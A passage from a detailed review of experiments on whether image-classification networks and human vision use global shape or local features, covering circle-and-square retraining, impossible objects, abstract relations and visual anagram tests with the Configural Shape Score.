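| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary and repainted photographs | 73.3% |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 54.8% |
| Vision transformer, trained to fill in hidden patches | 93.7% |

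The network trained only on repainted photographs, whose texture is misleading, had the highest shape bias of all the models tested, but it was worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 at detecting disrupted structure. Its score may be low partly because it had never trained on normal photographs. The network trained on both kinds is a better test, and it scored only about four points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50. Even that gain is uncertain, because Wen and colleagues did not retrain the ordinary network with the same settings.

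Wen and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the networks' responses. On a picture of an owl, the network trained on repainted images responded mainly to a single eye. An eye looks much the same in any style, so a network can learn to ignore texture by relying on a few such local features. Together with the Frankenstein result for a similar network, this is good evidence that a network can resist texture changes without using global shape.

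The gap between people and ordinary networks is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues made the disrupted pictures match the photograph on the features of a convolutional network. This may partly explain why other convolutional networks represent the pictures and the photograph similarly, and it doesn't put people at the same disadvantage.

The top-scoring transformer, which beat people, had learned to reconstruct missing patches, and Wen and colleagues could still determine each patch's position from its later layers. Its features therefore contain information about layout, but the test does not show that a classifier built on them would use it. Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to give disrupted pictures separate labels. It scored 98.6%, but it may have learned to recognize traces left by the synthesis program.

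### Arrangement in the human visual cortex

People can be sensitive to arrangement even if some stages of their visual system are not. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, used a similar odd-one-out task and also scanned people's brains. People easily picked out the natural object from synthetic pictures with the same features in the wrong places. Jagadeesh and Gardner could not make the same choice from the responses of brain regions that specialize in objects, and ImageNet-trained networks also failed to make it.

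Jagadeesh and Gardner's explanation is that these regions supply a flexible set of texture-like features, which later processing assembles into objects. Jagadeesh (2022), in the dissertation *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, adds that attention is necessary to turn these features into a form that supports object perception. Jagadeesh and Gardner could still recover some information about arrangement by weighting the brain responses differently for each image.

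Recordings from monkeys partly match these results. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* found that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object processing, grouped pictures by texture more than by shape, much as networks do. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* tested face-selective neurons, which respond more strongly to objects that happen to look like faces than to similar objects that don't. Cutting the pictures into quarters and shuffling them reduced this preference significantly but did not remove it, so the neurons were sensitive to both the parts and their arrangement.

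Other recordings suggest that brain scans, which average over many thousands of neurons, may miss some of the cortex's sensitivity. Electrodes record from a few neurons at a time. *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* reports recordings from 258 sites in an object-selective region of the human brain. All five groups of electrodes responded more to intact pictures of people and animals than to scrambled ones. In three groups, the average responses showed a large difference of 1.8 to 2.7 standard deviations. However, scrambling can destroy features as well as rearrange them, whereas Jagadeesh and Gardner had matched the features. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* supports a more gradual change, with neurons at later stages increasingly preferring object-like images to texture-like ones.

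People still behave differently from ordinary networks, because they detect and use arrangements of features that the networks mostly miss. Given Jagadeesh and Gardner's result, this difference probably lies in what the brain does with features after object-selective cortex has represented them. A standard network may be a fair model of the features in that region but lack the later processing. If so, a close match between the network's responses and brain scans of the region is no evidence that the network recognizes objects by their global shape.

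## Networks retrained on circles, squares and other simple shapes

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments had been trained on photographs. They may have ignored global shape only because photographs rarely require a network to use the arrangement of an object's parts. In their 2020 study, Baker and colleagues retrained networks to tell circles from squares, then tested them on figures with the pieces of one shape arranged in the layout of the other.

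### Learning to tell circles from squares

Baker and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and replaced its 1,000 output categories with two, "circle" and "square". They used both unrestricted retraining and restricted retraining, which adjusted only the 8,192 weights between the last 4,096 features and the two outputs.

The training pictures came from a set of 16,000 white outlines that varied in position and ranged in size from a few pixels to nearly the whole image. Baker and colleagues set aside a fifth of them to check what the network had learned. AlexNet misclassified 1.7% of these after restricted retraining and 1.0% after unrestricted retraining. VGG-19, which received only restricted retraining and half as many pictures, misclassified 2.3%.

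The outlines had no texture, colour or background, so features learned from photographs must carry some information about shape. But a circle and a square differ in almost every short stretch of contour, because a circle curves everywhere and a square has straight edges and corners. A network could tell them apart by detecting one straight edge.

### Squares made of curves and circles made of corners

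Baker and colleagues drew eight test figures to separate the effect of local contour pieces from that of overall shape. Four were squares with edges made of half-circles, and four were circles with edges made of right-angled corners. Each group included large and small figures, with large and small pieces.

After either kind of retraining, AlexNet classified all four squares made of curves as circles. It classified the two large circles made of corners as squares, with at least 99.4% confidence, and the two small ones as circles. Its answer matched the overall shape for only two of the eight figures. VGG-19 gave the same eight answers. Baker and colleagues think that the corners in the small circles were too fine for the network's filters to detect.

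These results fit the local contour feature hypothesis, but they come from only eight figures, and AlexNet classified six of them as circles. It may have defaulted to "circle" for anything without clear straight edges or corners. That default would also explain why it classified the squares made of curves as circles. The strongest evidence for local contours is therefore the two large circles that AlexNet confidently classified as squares.

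Baker and colleagues did not test people on these figures. They assumed, very plausibly, that nobody would call a square made of curves a circle. But a person who had learned the task from plain outlines might be unsure whether to classify the figures by their pieces or by their overall arrangement.

The unrestricted retraining is also a weaker test of what AlexNet could learn than it seems. AlexNet's existing features already solved the task almost perfectly, so new ones could have improved its performance only slightly. Training also stopped after 1,620 batches of 32 pictures, or about four passes through the training set. The similar results from the two kinds of retraining show that AlexNet did not need new features for this task, but it may still have been able to learn them.

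### A network trained to resist misleading texture

Baker and colleagues gave the same task to a ResNet-50 whose shape bias Geirhos and colleagues had raised by training it partly on repainted photographs. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on plain circles and squares after unrestricted retraining.

This network classified all eight test figures as circles. Baker and colleagues then tested it on five more figures, and it gave "square" a higher probability than "circle" only for a rectangle and a right-angled triangle. It labelled both a rhombus and a rectangle with extra corners sticking out from its sides as circles.

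These answers provide no evidence that the network used global shape, but they do not support the local contour feature hypothesis either. The rectangle with extra corners consisted entirely of straight edges and right angles, so a network that relied on them should have answered "square". This ResNet-50 had apparently learned to classify a narrow range of plain figures as squares and everything else as circles.

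### Looking for overall shape in AlexNet's layers

AlexNet's layers might have represented overall shape even though its answers did not follow it. To check, Baker and colleagues correlated each layer's responses to a plain circle, a plain square, a large circle made of corners and a large square made of curves. The second layer's responses to the two circles were the most similar, as expected if it represented overall shape.

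A simpler explanation is that the two circles had white pixels in roughly the same places. Baker and colleagues supported this with a small circle and a small square near the top left of the image. The responses depended more on size and position than on shape. The two small figures produced responses similar to each other, and so did the two large test figures, although the figures in each pair differed in both pieces and layout.

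In most of the later layers, the network responded most similarly to the circle made of corners and the square made of curves, which differ in both their pieces and their layout. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network may have responded to the many sharp points in both. The half-circles in the squares made of curves meet at points, a local feature that appears in neither plain circles nor plain squares. The figures therefore contrasted curves with corners less cleanly than intended.

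### Training on shapes made of varied pieces

Baker and colleagues next tried to make the pieces useless for telling circles from squares. They drew both shapes from four kinds of element: plain lines, squiggles, cloud shapes and stars. Each kind appeared in 1,369 circles and 1,369 squares, so the kind of element did not predict the label.

AlexNet reached 99.95% accuracy on this task after restricted retraining and 100% after unrestricted retraining. Baker and colleagues then repeated the test with the original eight figures. The table shows how many of AlexNet's answers matched the overall shape, and how many would have matched if it had always answered "circle".

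| Test figures | Trained on plain outlines | Trained on varied pieces | Always answering "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 large circles made of corners | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 small circles made of corners | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 squares made of curves | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 4 |

AlexNet's rise from two to six correct answers overstates the success of the new training, because the network answered "circle" for six of the eight figures. It differed from a network that always gives that answer only on the two squares it got right. VGG-19 improved from two to four and still classified the large circles made of corners as squares.

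*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses an argument by Bowers and colleagues that many reported similarities between networks and people come from tests that were unlikely to show a difference. The eight figures were such a test for the retrained AlexNet, because it could have classified them correctly using features other than overall shape. Baker and colleagues therefore ran three harder tests.

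### Broken figures and larger corners

In one of these tests, Baker and colleagues took the four figures whose labels had changed after retraining and broke each one into large, disconnected fragments, which destroyed the overall circle or square. AlexNet gave all four broken figures the same labels as before, with at least 96% confidence. Its scores before the softmax did not change significantly either.

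This is good evidence that AlexNet did not need the complete figure, but the network had to choose between "circle" and "square" and had never trained on a figure that was neither. A person with the same two options might also call a few separated arcs a circle. Baker and colleagues compared the scores before the softmax because these, unlike probabilities, do not have to sum to one. But those scores came from training on only two categories, so they need not fall when a figure belongs to neither. With only four figures, a statistical test could also easily miss a moderate change.

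Baker and colleagues also drew a circle from fewer, larger corners. Its overall size was well within AlexNet's training range, yet AlexNet classified it as a square with 84.6% confidence. This is a single picture, but it is useful because a bias toward answering "circle" cannot explain the error.

### The coarse-filter explanation

Baker and colleagues conclude that AlexNet had learned to rely on coarser filters, which respond to longer stretches of contour and smooth over small details. Such a filter responds to a ring of small corners as it would to a smooth curve. It still responds to a piece of contour, not to how the pieces fit together.

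A simple calculation shows why the size of the corners matters. Suppose the contour departs from a perfect circle in a regular ripple of wavelength λ, and a filter smooths it with a bell-shaped weighting of width σ. Smoothing multiplies the height of the ripple by

exp(−2π²σ²/λ²)

If σ is 10 pixels and the ripple repeats every 20 pixels, less than 1% of the ripple's height remains, and the filter's output is close to a smooth arc. If the ripple repeats every 80 pixels, 73% of its height remains, so the filter responds to the corners and the network has evidence for a square.

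The same explanation also applies to the broken figures. A large fragment of a circle made of small corners still contains a long, gentle curve after smoothing, and a filter that slides across the image responds to that curve wherever it is.

Because restricted retraining worked about as well as unrestricted retraining, Baker and colleagues think that AlexNet already had coarse filters from its training on photographs and only had to give them more weight. This is plausible, but they inferred it from AlexNet's answers. They did not identify the filters or check whether removing them changed the answers.

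They also distinguish ignoring small details of a contour from representing how an object's parts are arranged. Smoothing the outlines of two pine trees removes the differences between their needles and shows that their overall shapes are similar, but smoothing does not record that a dog's head and tail are at opposite ends of its body. Baker and colleagues drew a dog from a few tilted rectangles, which people recognize easily. For this drawing, an AlexNet with its original ImageNet categories gave 32 other objects a higher probability than any of its 120 kinds of dog.

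### Circles and squares made of randomly tilted lines

In the remaining test, which used many more pictures, Baker and colleagues placed short lines around invisible circles and squares, as in the varied training set, but tilted each line at random. The lines' positions still followed the shape, but the angles between neighbouring lines no longer depended on it.

AlexNet classified 1,350 of the 1,369 circles correctly but only 59 of the 1,369 squares, for a total of 1,409 correct out of 2,738, or 51.5%. The paper gives 59.3%, apparently because it divides by 2,378 instead of 2,738. The correct figure is even less favourable to the network because it is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

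AlexNet was still slightly sensitive to the difference, though its overall accuracy doesn't show this. It answered "square" for 59 squares and only 19 circles, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. A lower threshold for answering "square" might have improved its accuracy. If its scores for each shape follow a bell curve of the same width, as is usually assumed, the best threshold would have given about 60% accuracy, which is still very poor for a network that had scored 100% on its training task.

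The training had not forced AlexNet to use global shape, because the angles between neighbouring pieces also distinguished circles from squares. Neighbouring pieces always differed in direction by 12 to 60 degrees in the training circles, and by either 0 or 90 degrees in the squares. Varying the pieces had removed their appearance as a local cue, but a network could still solve the task by comparing the directions of two neighbours.

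Baker and colleagues point out that randomly tilted lines may also be hard to smooth into a continuous contour. For some of the smallest figures, the tilting may have disturbed the overall shape. The test therefore shows that AlexNet could not recognize the layout from these lines, but it does not show exactly why.

Baker and colleagues suspect that feedforward networks will not learn the spatial relations between parts if local contours are enough to separate the training categories. This may be too pessimistic, since *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* found some sensitivity to arrangement after training on natural images. But the problem behind their suspicion is the main difficulty with retraining experiments, because networks can use local information to solve a task that seems to require global shape.

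### Rectangles and letters with local solutions

*Teaching deep networks to see shape* also tests whether networks fail to use shape because of their training or their architecture. When colour or texture also indicated the category, the networks relied on those cues more than on shape. The researchers then trained them on plain grey figures, either horizontal and vertical rectangles or L and T shapes. The networks could learn to classify these by shape, which suggests their earlier preference for colour and texture was a shortcut, not a limit of the architecture.

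This success does not require global shape either. A horizontal rectangle 60 pixels wide and 20 pixels high has 120 pixels of horizontal edge and 40 of vertical edge, while a vertical one has the reverse. A network can tell them apart by adding up its responses to each kind of edge across the image, without registering where the edges are. An L has one inward corner and a T has two, so adding up responses to inward corners would tell an L from a T as well.

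The simple classifier described earlier could not make these distinctions because it kept only the strongest response of each detector. A network that averages each detector's responses, as ResNet-50 does before its output layer, could make them because the average also reflects how much of each fragment an image contains.

### Fragments and templates

A network that has learned to classify by shape might also match each figure to a template, a stored pattern of where the contour should be. This failure differs from relying on a collection of fragments, because a template contains the positions of the parts. But a template does not distinguish changes that alter the relation between two parts from changes that only alter a distance.

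Suppose a figure consists of a horizontal bar 12 pixels long and a 4-pixel bar two pixels above it. Each bar is one pixel thick. The short bar could move up four pixels and stay above the long one, or move down four pixels and end up below it. The table shows how three kinds of classifier would respond to each move if each template stays in place.

| Classifier | Short bar moves up | Short bar moves down |
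|---|---|---|
| Collection of fragments | No change | No change |
| Template | Match falls from 16 pixels to 12 | Match falls from 16 pixels to 12 |
| Parts and their relations | Still "short above long" | Now "short below long" |

People tend to be much more sensitive to a change in the relation than to an equally large change that preserves it, but the networks that Biscione and colleagues tested were not. On its own, this result doesn't show whether the networks use fragments or templates, because relations have no special importance in either account.

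Scrambling can distinguish a template of the whole object from a collection of fragments, because it should ruin the match to the template but hardly affect the fragments. VGG-19 recognized most of the scrambled silhouettes, and the retrained AlexNet classified the figures the same way when they were in pieces, so both behaved much more like collections of fragments. But a network that failed on scrambled objects would not necessarily be using shape as people do, since it might have a rigid template. Showing that a network recognizes objects by their parts and the relations between them requires both tests.

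### Possible and impossible objects

In *A failure to learn object shape geometry*, Heinke, Wachman and colleagues (2021) used line drawings of possible and impossible objects. Each region of an impossible object, such as the Penrose triangle, looks normal, but the whole could not exist as a solid in three dimensions. The researchers slightly changed each of 40 drawings of possible objects to make an impossible partner with almost the same number of lines and corners.

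They trained six architectures, including AlexNet, two versions of VGG and two of ResNet, to separate the two kinds. Each architecture started either from random weights or from weights learned on ImageNet. When they used the ImageNet weights, they trained only the fully connected part. For each run, they used 64 drawings for training and 16 for testing, and put both members of each pair in the same set. They rotated, flipped and enlarged the training drawings to produce 6,400 different pictures.

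The best network, a ResNet-18, classified 67.7% of the test drawings correctly. Twenty-four people averaged 86.7% on the same objects after six practice trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each drawing.

Even the networks' modest success had little to do with recognizing impossible objects. Maps of the image regions that most affected their answers often highlighted the empty background. Heinke and colleagues found that the impossible objects took up slightly less space, leaving about 10% more background. When they adjusted the sizes to reduce this difference, the networks' accuracy fell to between 45.6% and 54.5%, close to chance. Removing the drawings with the largest differences in background barely affected people's accuracy.

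This is a good example of how easily a network can find an unintended cue. It is weaker evidence about what networks could learn, because these networks had barely learned the training drawings either. With the adjusted sizes, no network averaged more than 64.2% on its own training pictures. The two VGG networks that started from random weights learned nothing from the training. Their training loss stayed at 0.69, the value for a network that gives each answer a probability of one half.

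Reviewers of the study objected to the small number of drawings. Heinke and colleagues replied that a large training set would make the comparison unfair, because people need no training on impossible objects. But people have years of experience with solid objects and drawings of them, while the networks had either no visual experience or only labelled photographs. A control experiment is a better response to the objection, because the networks were highly accurate when local features were enough to separate two kinds of line drawing. Unfamiliarity with line drawings therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

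To recognize an impossible object, a viewer also has to interpret the lines as surfaces in depth and notice that the surfaces conflict. A network could fail at this even if it uses the layout of a flat silhouette well.

### Same or different, inside or outside, more or fewer

Baker and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks' trouble with global shape is part of a wider difficulty with abstract relations. They call a relation abstract if it can hold between any items. Sameness is an example, because it can hold between two triangles or between two blobs that nobody has seen before.

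They retrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on three tasks. In the first, a picture contained two blob-like outlines, and the network had to decide whether they had the same shape. In the second, the network had to decide whether a red dot was inside or outside the only closed outline in a picture that also contained 22 open fragments. In the third, the picture contained two polygons, and the network had to decide whether the one with a red dot had more or fewer sides than the other.

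After training, Baker and colleagues tested each network on new kinds of figures that followed the same rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 50%. Ranges show how results varied across the new kinds of figures.

| Task | AlexNet, last layer retrained | AlexNet, all weights retrained | AlexNet, new figures | ResNet-50, all weights retrained | ResNet-50, new figures |
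|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 54.4 | 82.2 | 50–58 | 56.0 | 45–50 |
| Inside or outside | 51.0 | 74.0 | 57–65 | 99.8 | 60–77 |
| More or fewer sides | 84.4 | 99.7 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The paper's abstract attributes the 82.2% to restricted retraining, but the results section makes clear that it came from unrestricted retraining.

People learned from 150 examples with feedback, without being told the rule. Six people did the first task, six the second and twelve the third. On average, their accuracy on the new figures was well above chance and did not differ significantly from their accuracy at the end of training. With groups this small, the experiments could have missed a moderate drop, but not one as large as the networks'.

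#### What the networks learned instead

The polygons show most clearly how a network can succeed without learning the rule. The training polygons had three, four or five sides. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network used the angle of the corners near the dot. A triangle has 60-degree corners and always had fewer sides than the other polygon, while a pentagon has 108-degree corners and always had more. The network needed to check the other polygon only when the corners near the dot belonged to a square.

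A network that used only the polygon with the dot, and guessed when that polygon was a square, would be 83.3% accurate if all pairings were equally common. It would be right on the two thirds of pictures where the dot is on a triangle or pentagon, and on half of the remaining third, where the dot is on a square. This is very close to the 84.4% that AlexNet reached with restricted retraining.

The same rule predicts the errors on new figures. The test polygons had six, eight or ten sides, with corners of 120, 135 or 144 degrees. These are all wider than a pentagon's corners, so a network that associates wide corners with "more" should give that answer every time. AlexNet did so for all 100 test pictures after unrestricted retraining and for 99 after restricted retraining. This agreement makes the explanation much more convincing, though it does not prove that AlexNet used the angles.

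One of the twelve people also did well in training and poorly on the new polygons. Baker and colleagues think this person may have memorized combinations, such as a dot in a square next to a triangle. People can use such rules too, although most of the twelve did not.

For the first task, the training pictures used only 20 different outlines. These form 20 matching pairs and 190 non-matching ones, so a network could learn which features occur together without comparing two shapes. This would explain why AlexNet fell from 82% to 58% on new blobs. It classified every pair of rectangles as "same", perhaps because rectangles have few distinguishing local features.

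The results for the second task are more mixed. ResNet-50 reached 76.7% on new outlines with more bends, which is clearly better than guessing, but only 60% on much larger outlines. Baker and colleagues suspected that AlexNet was using the dot's distance from the nearest line, but when they moved the dot to every position in a picture, its errors did not follow that pattern. Whatever it had learned carried over partly to new figures but was not the relation "inside".

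#### Whether the difficulty is general

Three tasks and two networks are too few to show that convolutional networks cannot learn abstract relations. ResNet-50's failure on "same or different" is particularly hard to interpret, because the network did not master the training pictures. Baker and colleagues cite other studies in which ResNets did better on such tasks, so the training settings may have caused this failure. They also cite Puebla and Bowers, who found that ResNet-50 failed when the test images differed from the training images at the pixel level.

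*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that networks learned the relation through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from training on one narrow set of pictures, where a network can do well by learning the particular shapes in that set.

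*SpatialSim* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which ordinary convolutional networks struggled to compare two shapes in one picture but did better when they received each shape separately. Kim and colleagues relate this to perceptual grouping, by which people separate a scene into objects before comparing them. An ordinary convolutional network given both shapes in one picture has to separate and compare them at the same time.

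Network design may also help with other relations. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) tested four architectures on rules such as "constant in shape". The Scattering Compositional Learner generalized better than ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and of the four it behaved most like people.

A network could also fail to learn an abstract relation and still use global shape. For example, it could recognize a wolf by the positions of its head, legs and tail without a general concept of "same" or "inside". Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the network could have used local features to solve their first task for the blobs, so the experiment does not directly test the use of global shape. It does show that a network can reach high accuracy on a relational task without learning the relation, which is a good reason to distrust success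 on familiar figures.

### Quadrilaterals without retraining

A network retrained on a small set of simple figures can easily learn shortcuts. Researchers can instead leave the network unchanged and compare its responses to simple shapes with people's judgements. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* did this with 330 people, who searched for a shape that differed from the others. Exact geometric properties, such as parallel sides and right angles, better predicted which differences people found easy to see than a convolutional network's responses did.

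Pajot and colleagues extended this comparison to many newer networks. They used 11 quadrilaterals, from a square to completely irregular figures, and measured how different each pair looked to people and how different each network's responses to the pair were. For the best networks, the correlation with people was close to 0.9, compared with 0.68 for a model based on the list of geometric properties. Two halves of the human data correlated at 0.99, so even the best networks did not fully match people.

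The size of the training set mattered most. Every network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories did worse than the list of properties, while every network trained on LAION-2B, the largest collection in the comparison, did better. Vision transformers had a modest advantage overall, but that advantage was no longer significant when Pajot and colleagues compared them only with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design.

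This suggests that AlexNet and ResNet-50 did poorly partly because of their limited training, and that a network can become more sensitive to simple shapes without being trained on circles and squares. It is not yet evidence that the networks use global shape, because a square and an irregular quadrilateral differ in their corner angles, which a network can measure one corner at a time. Pajot and colleagues also used whichever layer of each network best matched people, so the correlations show what that layer represents, not what the network would use to name an object.

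## Pairs of different objects made from the same image pieces

Comparing two different objects made from the same pieces is a cleaner test than comparing quadrilaterals. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. In one pair, 16 square tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, just as the letters of "listen" can be rearranged to spell "silent".

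A network that ignores arrangement keeps its accuracy when an experimenter shuffles a photograph or flips half a silhouette, because the correct label stays the same. In an anagram pair, the correct label changes with the arrangement, so such a network must get at least one of the two pictures wrong. Psychologists use the same idea to study people. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* reports that whether an object looks alive affects vision even when features such as texture cannot explain the effect.

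### How a diffusion model makes an anagram

A diffusion model starts from random noise and makes a picture by repeatedly predicting how much of each pixel's value is noise and removing a little of that noise. A text description guides the predictions. Doshi and colleagues adapted a method by Geng, Park and Owens that makes one image satisfy two descriptions. Each described an animal painted in simple black paint on a grey background.

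Let z be the noisy image at some step, and let Π be the operation that moves its 16 tiles into the second order. The model predicts the noise twice, once for each layout:

ε<sub>1</sub> = ε(z, "wolf")

ε<sub>2</sub> = ε(Π(z), "elephant")

The second prediction describes the rearranged image, so its tiles are in the wrong places for the first. The program moves them back with the reverse operation, Π<sup>−1</sup>, and averages the two predictions:

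ε = ½ [ε<sub>1</sub> + Π<sup>−1</sup>(ε<sub>2</sub>)]

Suppose one pixel lies in the wolf's top left tile, which becomes part of the elephant's bottom row. If the model predicts noise of 0.6 for that pixel in the wolf and 0.2 in the elephant, the program uses the average, 0.4. Over many steps, every tile comes to work in both animals.

The published formulas seem to contain two slips. They use the first animal's description in both predictions, which would produce two wolves. They also add the predictions instead of averaging them, although the next step requires a single estimate of the noise.

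The generator first makes a picture 64 pixels wide, then uses it to start a second round at 256 pixels. Each tile in the finished picture is 64 pixels wide. The program picks the tiles' second order at random from about 21 trillion possibilities.

### The Configural Shape Score

The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model names both objects correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> × b<sub>i</sub>

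Here N is the number of pairs, a<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model names the first picture of pair i correctly and 0 otherwise, and b<sub>i</sub> is the same for the second picture. A pair with only one correct answer therefore adds nothing to the score.

The test uses nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, including three for frogs and eleven for lizards. For networks that use these labels, Doshi and colleagues gave each animal the score of its highest-scoring label and took the animal with the highest score as the network's answer.

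There are 72 pairs, which matches the number of ordered pairs of different animals that can be drawn from nine (9 × 8). Each pair is therefore worth 1.39 percentage points, and the published scores are all multiples of that, apart from rounding. A model that guesses at random has a 1.2% chance of getting both pictures in a pair right (1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81), which averages to fewer than one of the 72 pairs.

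A network that uses only the pieces would give both pictures the same label and score zero, which is worse than guessing. But a network could score well above the 1/81 expected from guessing and still make little use of arrangement. Suppose the pieces look partly like a wolf and partly like an elephant, and some irrelevant detail randomly determines which of the two labels the network gives each picture. The network would then get both right a quarter of the time, or in 18 of the 72 pairs. Scores below about 25% are therefore weak evidence that a model uses arrangement.

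### What the models scored

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table gives some of the scores they report. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

| Model | Pairs correct, out of 72 | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9 | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 4 | 5.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.7% |
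| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), trained on labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, base size | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, base size | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP, giant size | 56 | 77.8% |

The difference of five pairs between ResNet-50 and the transformer trained on labels could easily be due to chance, but the larger differences are reliable. Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

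ImageNet accuracy does not explain the differences. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), yet SigLIP got more than three times as many pairs right. The two models are also the same size and cut images into patches of the same width, so training must matter a great deal. However, they differ in both their training images and their training task, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

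#### Convolutional networks trained on more data

It is harder to tell whether convolutional networks would gain as much from better training. Doshi and colleagues tested several trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, including a ResNet-50 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images and the BiT networks, a family of ResNets built to study large-scale training. They also tested the newer ConvNeXt designs. The paper plots these networks' scores without giving the numbers, but it names only transformers among the top scorers, so more data and a newer design did not bring a convolutional network to the top.

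That still does not show that convolution is the obstacle, because all the models in the test that learned from captions or by DINOv2's method were transformers. A convolutional network trained in either way would be a much better comparison.

Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to training tasks that link a small part of an image to the whole. They found that learning to fill in hidden patches was not enough for high scores. A transformer trained to fill in patches did best in Wen and colleagues' test of disrupted structure, but that test did not require it to name the object.

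#### How a transformer keeps track of position

Architecture made a clear difference among transformers trained on labels. A transformer needs a way to mark where each patch came from. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for each patch's absolute position. Relative encodings instead include the offset between two patches when the network compares them. One type, rotary encoding, rotates the vectors that represent the patches by angles that depend on their positions, so that position affects the comparison only through the offset.

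| Position encoding in ViT-B/16 | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|
| Absolute | 23.6% |
| Relative | 38.9% |
| Rotary | 51.4% |
| Rotary and absolute | 51.4% |
| Mixed rotary | 48.6% |
| Mixed rotary and absolute | 52.8% |

The four rotary versions differ by at most three pairs, so their order means little. The gap of 20 pairs between absolute and rotary encoding is too large to be due to chance. However, Doshi and colleagues do not report whether these models used the same training settings, and other experiments have shown that settings alone can greatly change a network's behaviour. Their 2026 conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes*, says that supervised transformers "fail" on anagrams, which is too sweeping for models that get half the pairs right.

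#### People on the same pictures

People saw each of the 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score as a line on a chart without giving the number, and in the text they write only that the best models approach human level. They describe the experiment as small and its result as an approximate baseline.

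The instructions may have raised the human score, because they explained the purpose of the task and so people knew what to look for. The answer icons may also have raised it by drawing people's attention to shape.

### Features at the seams

Rearranging tiles creates new contours where they meet, so a network might recognize the wolf from a small curve that appears only when two particular tiles touch, without using any wider arrangement. The pieces that reached the models were also not quite identical in the two orders. The models received only the central 224 by 224 pixels of each picture. This crop removed 23% of the picture's area, all from the outer tiles, and different tiles lie on the outside in each order.

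BagNets help check whether such small differences are enough. They resemble ResNets, but each of their units covers a square at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. They can detect small features at the seams but cannot relate distant ones. BagNet-33 classifies 61.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly but got only four anagram pairs right. Doshi and colleagues conclude that small features at the seams are not enough to solve the test.

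This is convincing for features up to 33 pixels wide, about half the width of a tile, but it does not rule out larger ones. An animal's head could span two or four neighbouring tiles, and a model that recognized the head would classify the picture correctly without using the layout of the rest of the body. A high score therefore shows that a model combines information across tiles, but not that it uses the animal's global shape. This distinction matters because *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* found that networks use arrangement up to an intermediate scale.

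Doshi and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected DINOv2's answers for each picture. Rearranging the tiles of one map into the other picture's order did not reproduce the other map, so a tile's importance depended on the tiles around it. The maps would also differ if the model relied on a head that only one of the two orders assembles.

### Why a higher shape bias hardly raises the score

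Doshi and colleagues compared stylized training on repainted photographs, adversarial training, and sparse training, which keeps only the strongest responses in each layer. All three substantially raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score.

A network can raise its shape bias by relying on local contours instead of texture. This doesn't help it tell apart the two pictures in an anagram pair, which have the same texture and nearly the same local contours. Across all 86 models, shape bias and performance on anagram pairs correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only 41% of the variation in the other.

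Low accuracy cannot explain this result, because Doshi and colleagues corrected shape bias for the pictures on which a model gave neither answer. If S is the number of shape answers, T the number of texture answers and N the number of pictures, their measure is

√(S / (S + T)) × √(S / N)

The corrected value is 17% for the imaginary network described earlier, which had a shape bias of 60% but named the shape on only 60 of 1,280 pictures.

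Even the corrected measure can rise without any change in the network. When Doshi and colleagues removed the misleading texture from the background of the test pictures and left it only inside the object, the models' shape bias rose substantially. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the gain from stylized training. Shape bias therefore partly measures how much misleading texture surrounds the object.

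In an earlier study, *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) found a similar gap with a different measure. They compared a network's responses to a photograph with its responses to the same photograph moved, rotated or resized, and to the photograph with its tiles shuffled. Their index is high when moving, rotating or resizing the photograph changes the responses little but shuffling its tiles changes them a lot. The table shows how four kinds of training changed the index.

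| Training | Change in shape bias | Change in index |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stylized | +0.600 | +0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | +0.511 | +0.08 |
| AlexNet, guided by a diffusion model | +0.382 | +0.045 |
| Sparse networks | +0.468 | −0.05 |

The gain from adversarial training may not be trivial, since an ordinary ResNet-50 scores only 0.24 on this index. As in other tests that shuffle photographs, the seams between pieces are a problem. But stylized training, which had the largest effect on shape bias, barely changed the index.

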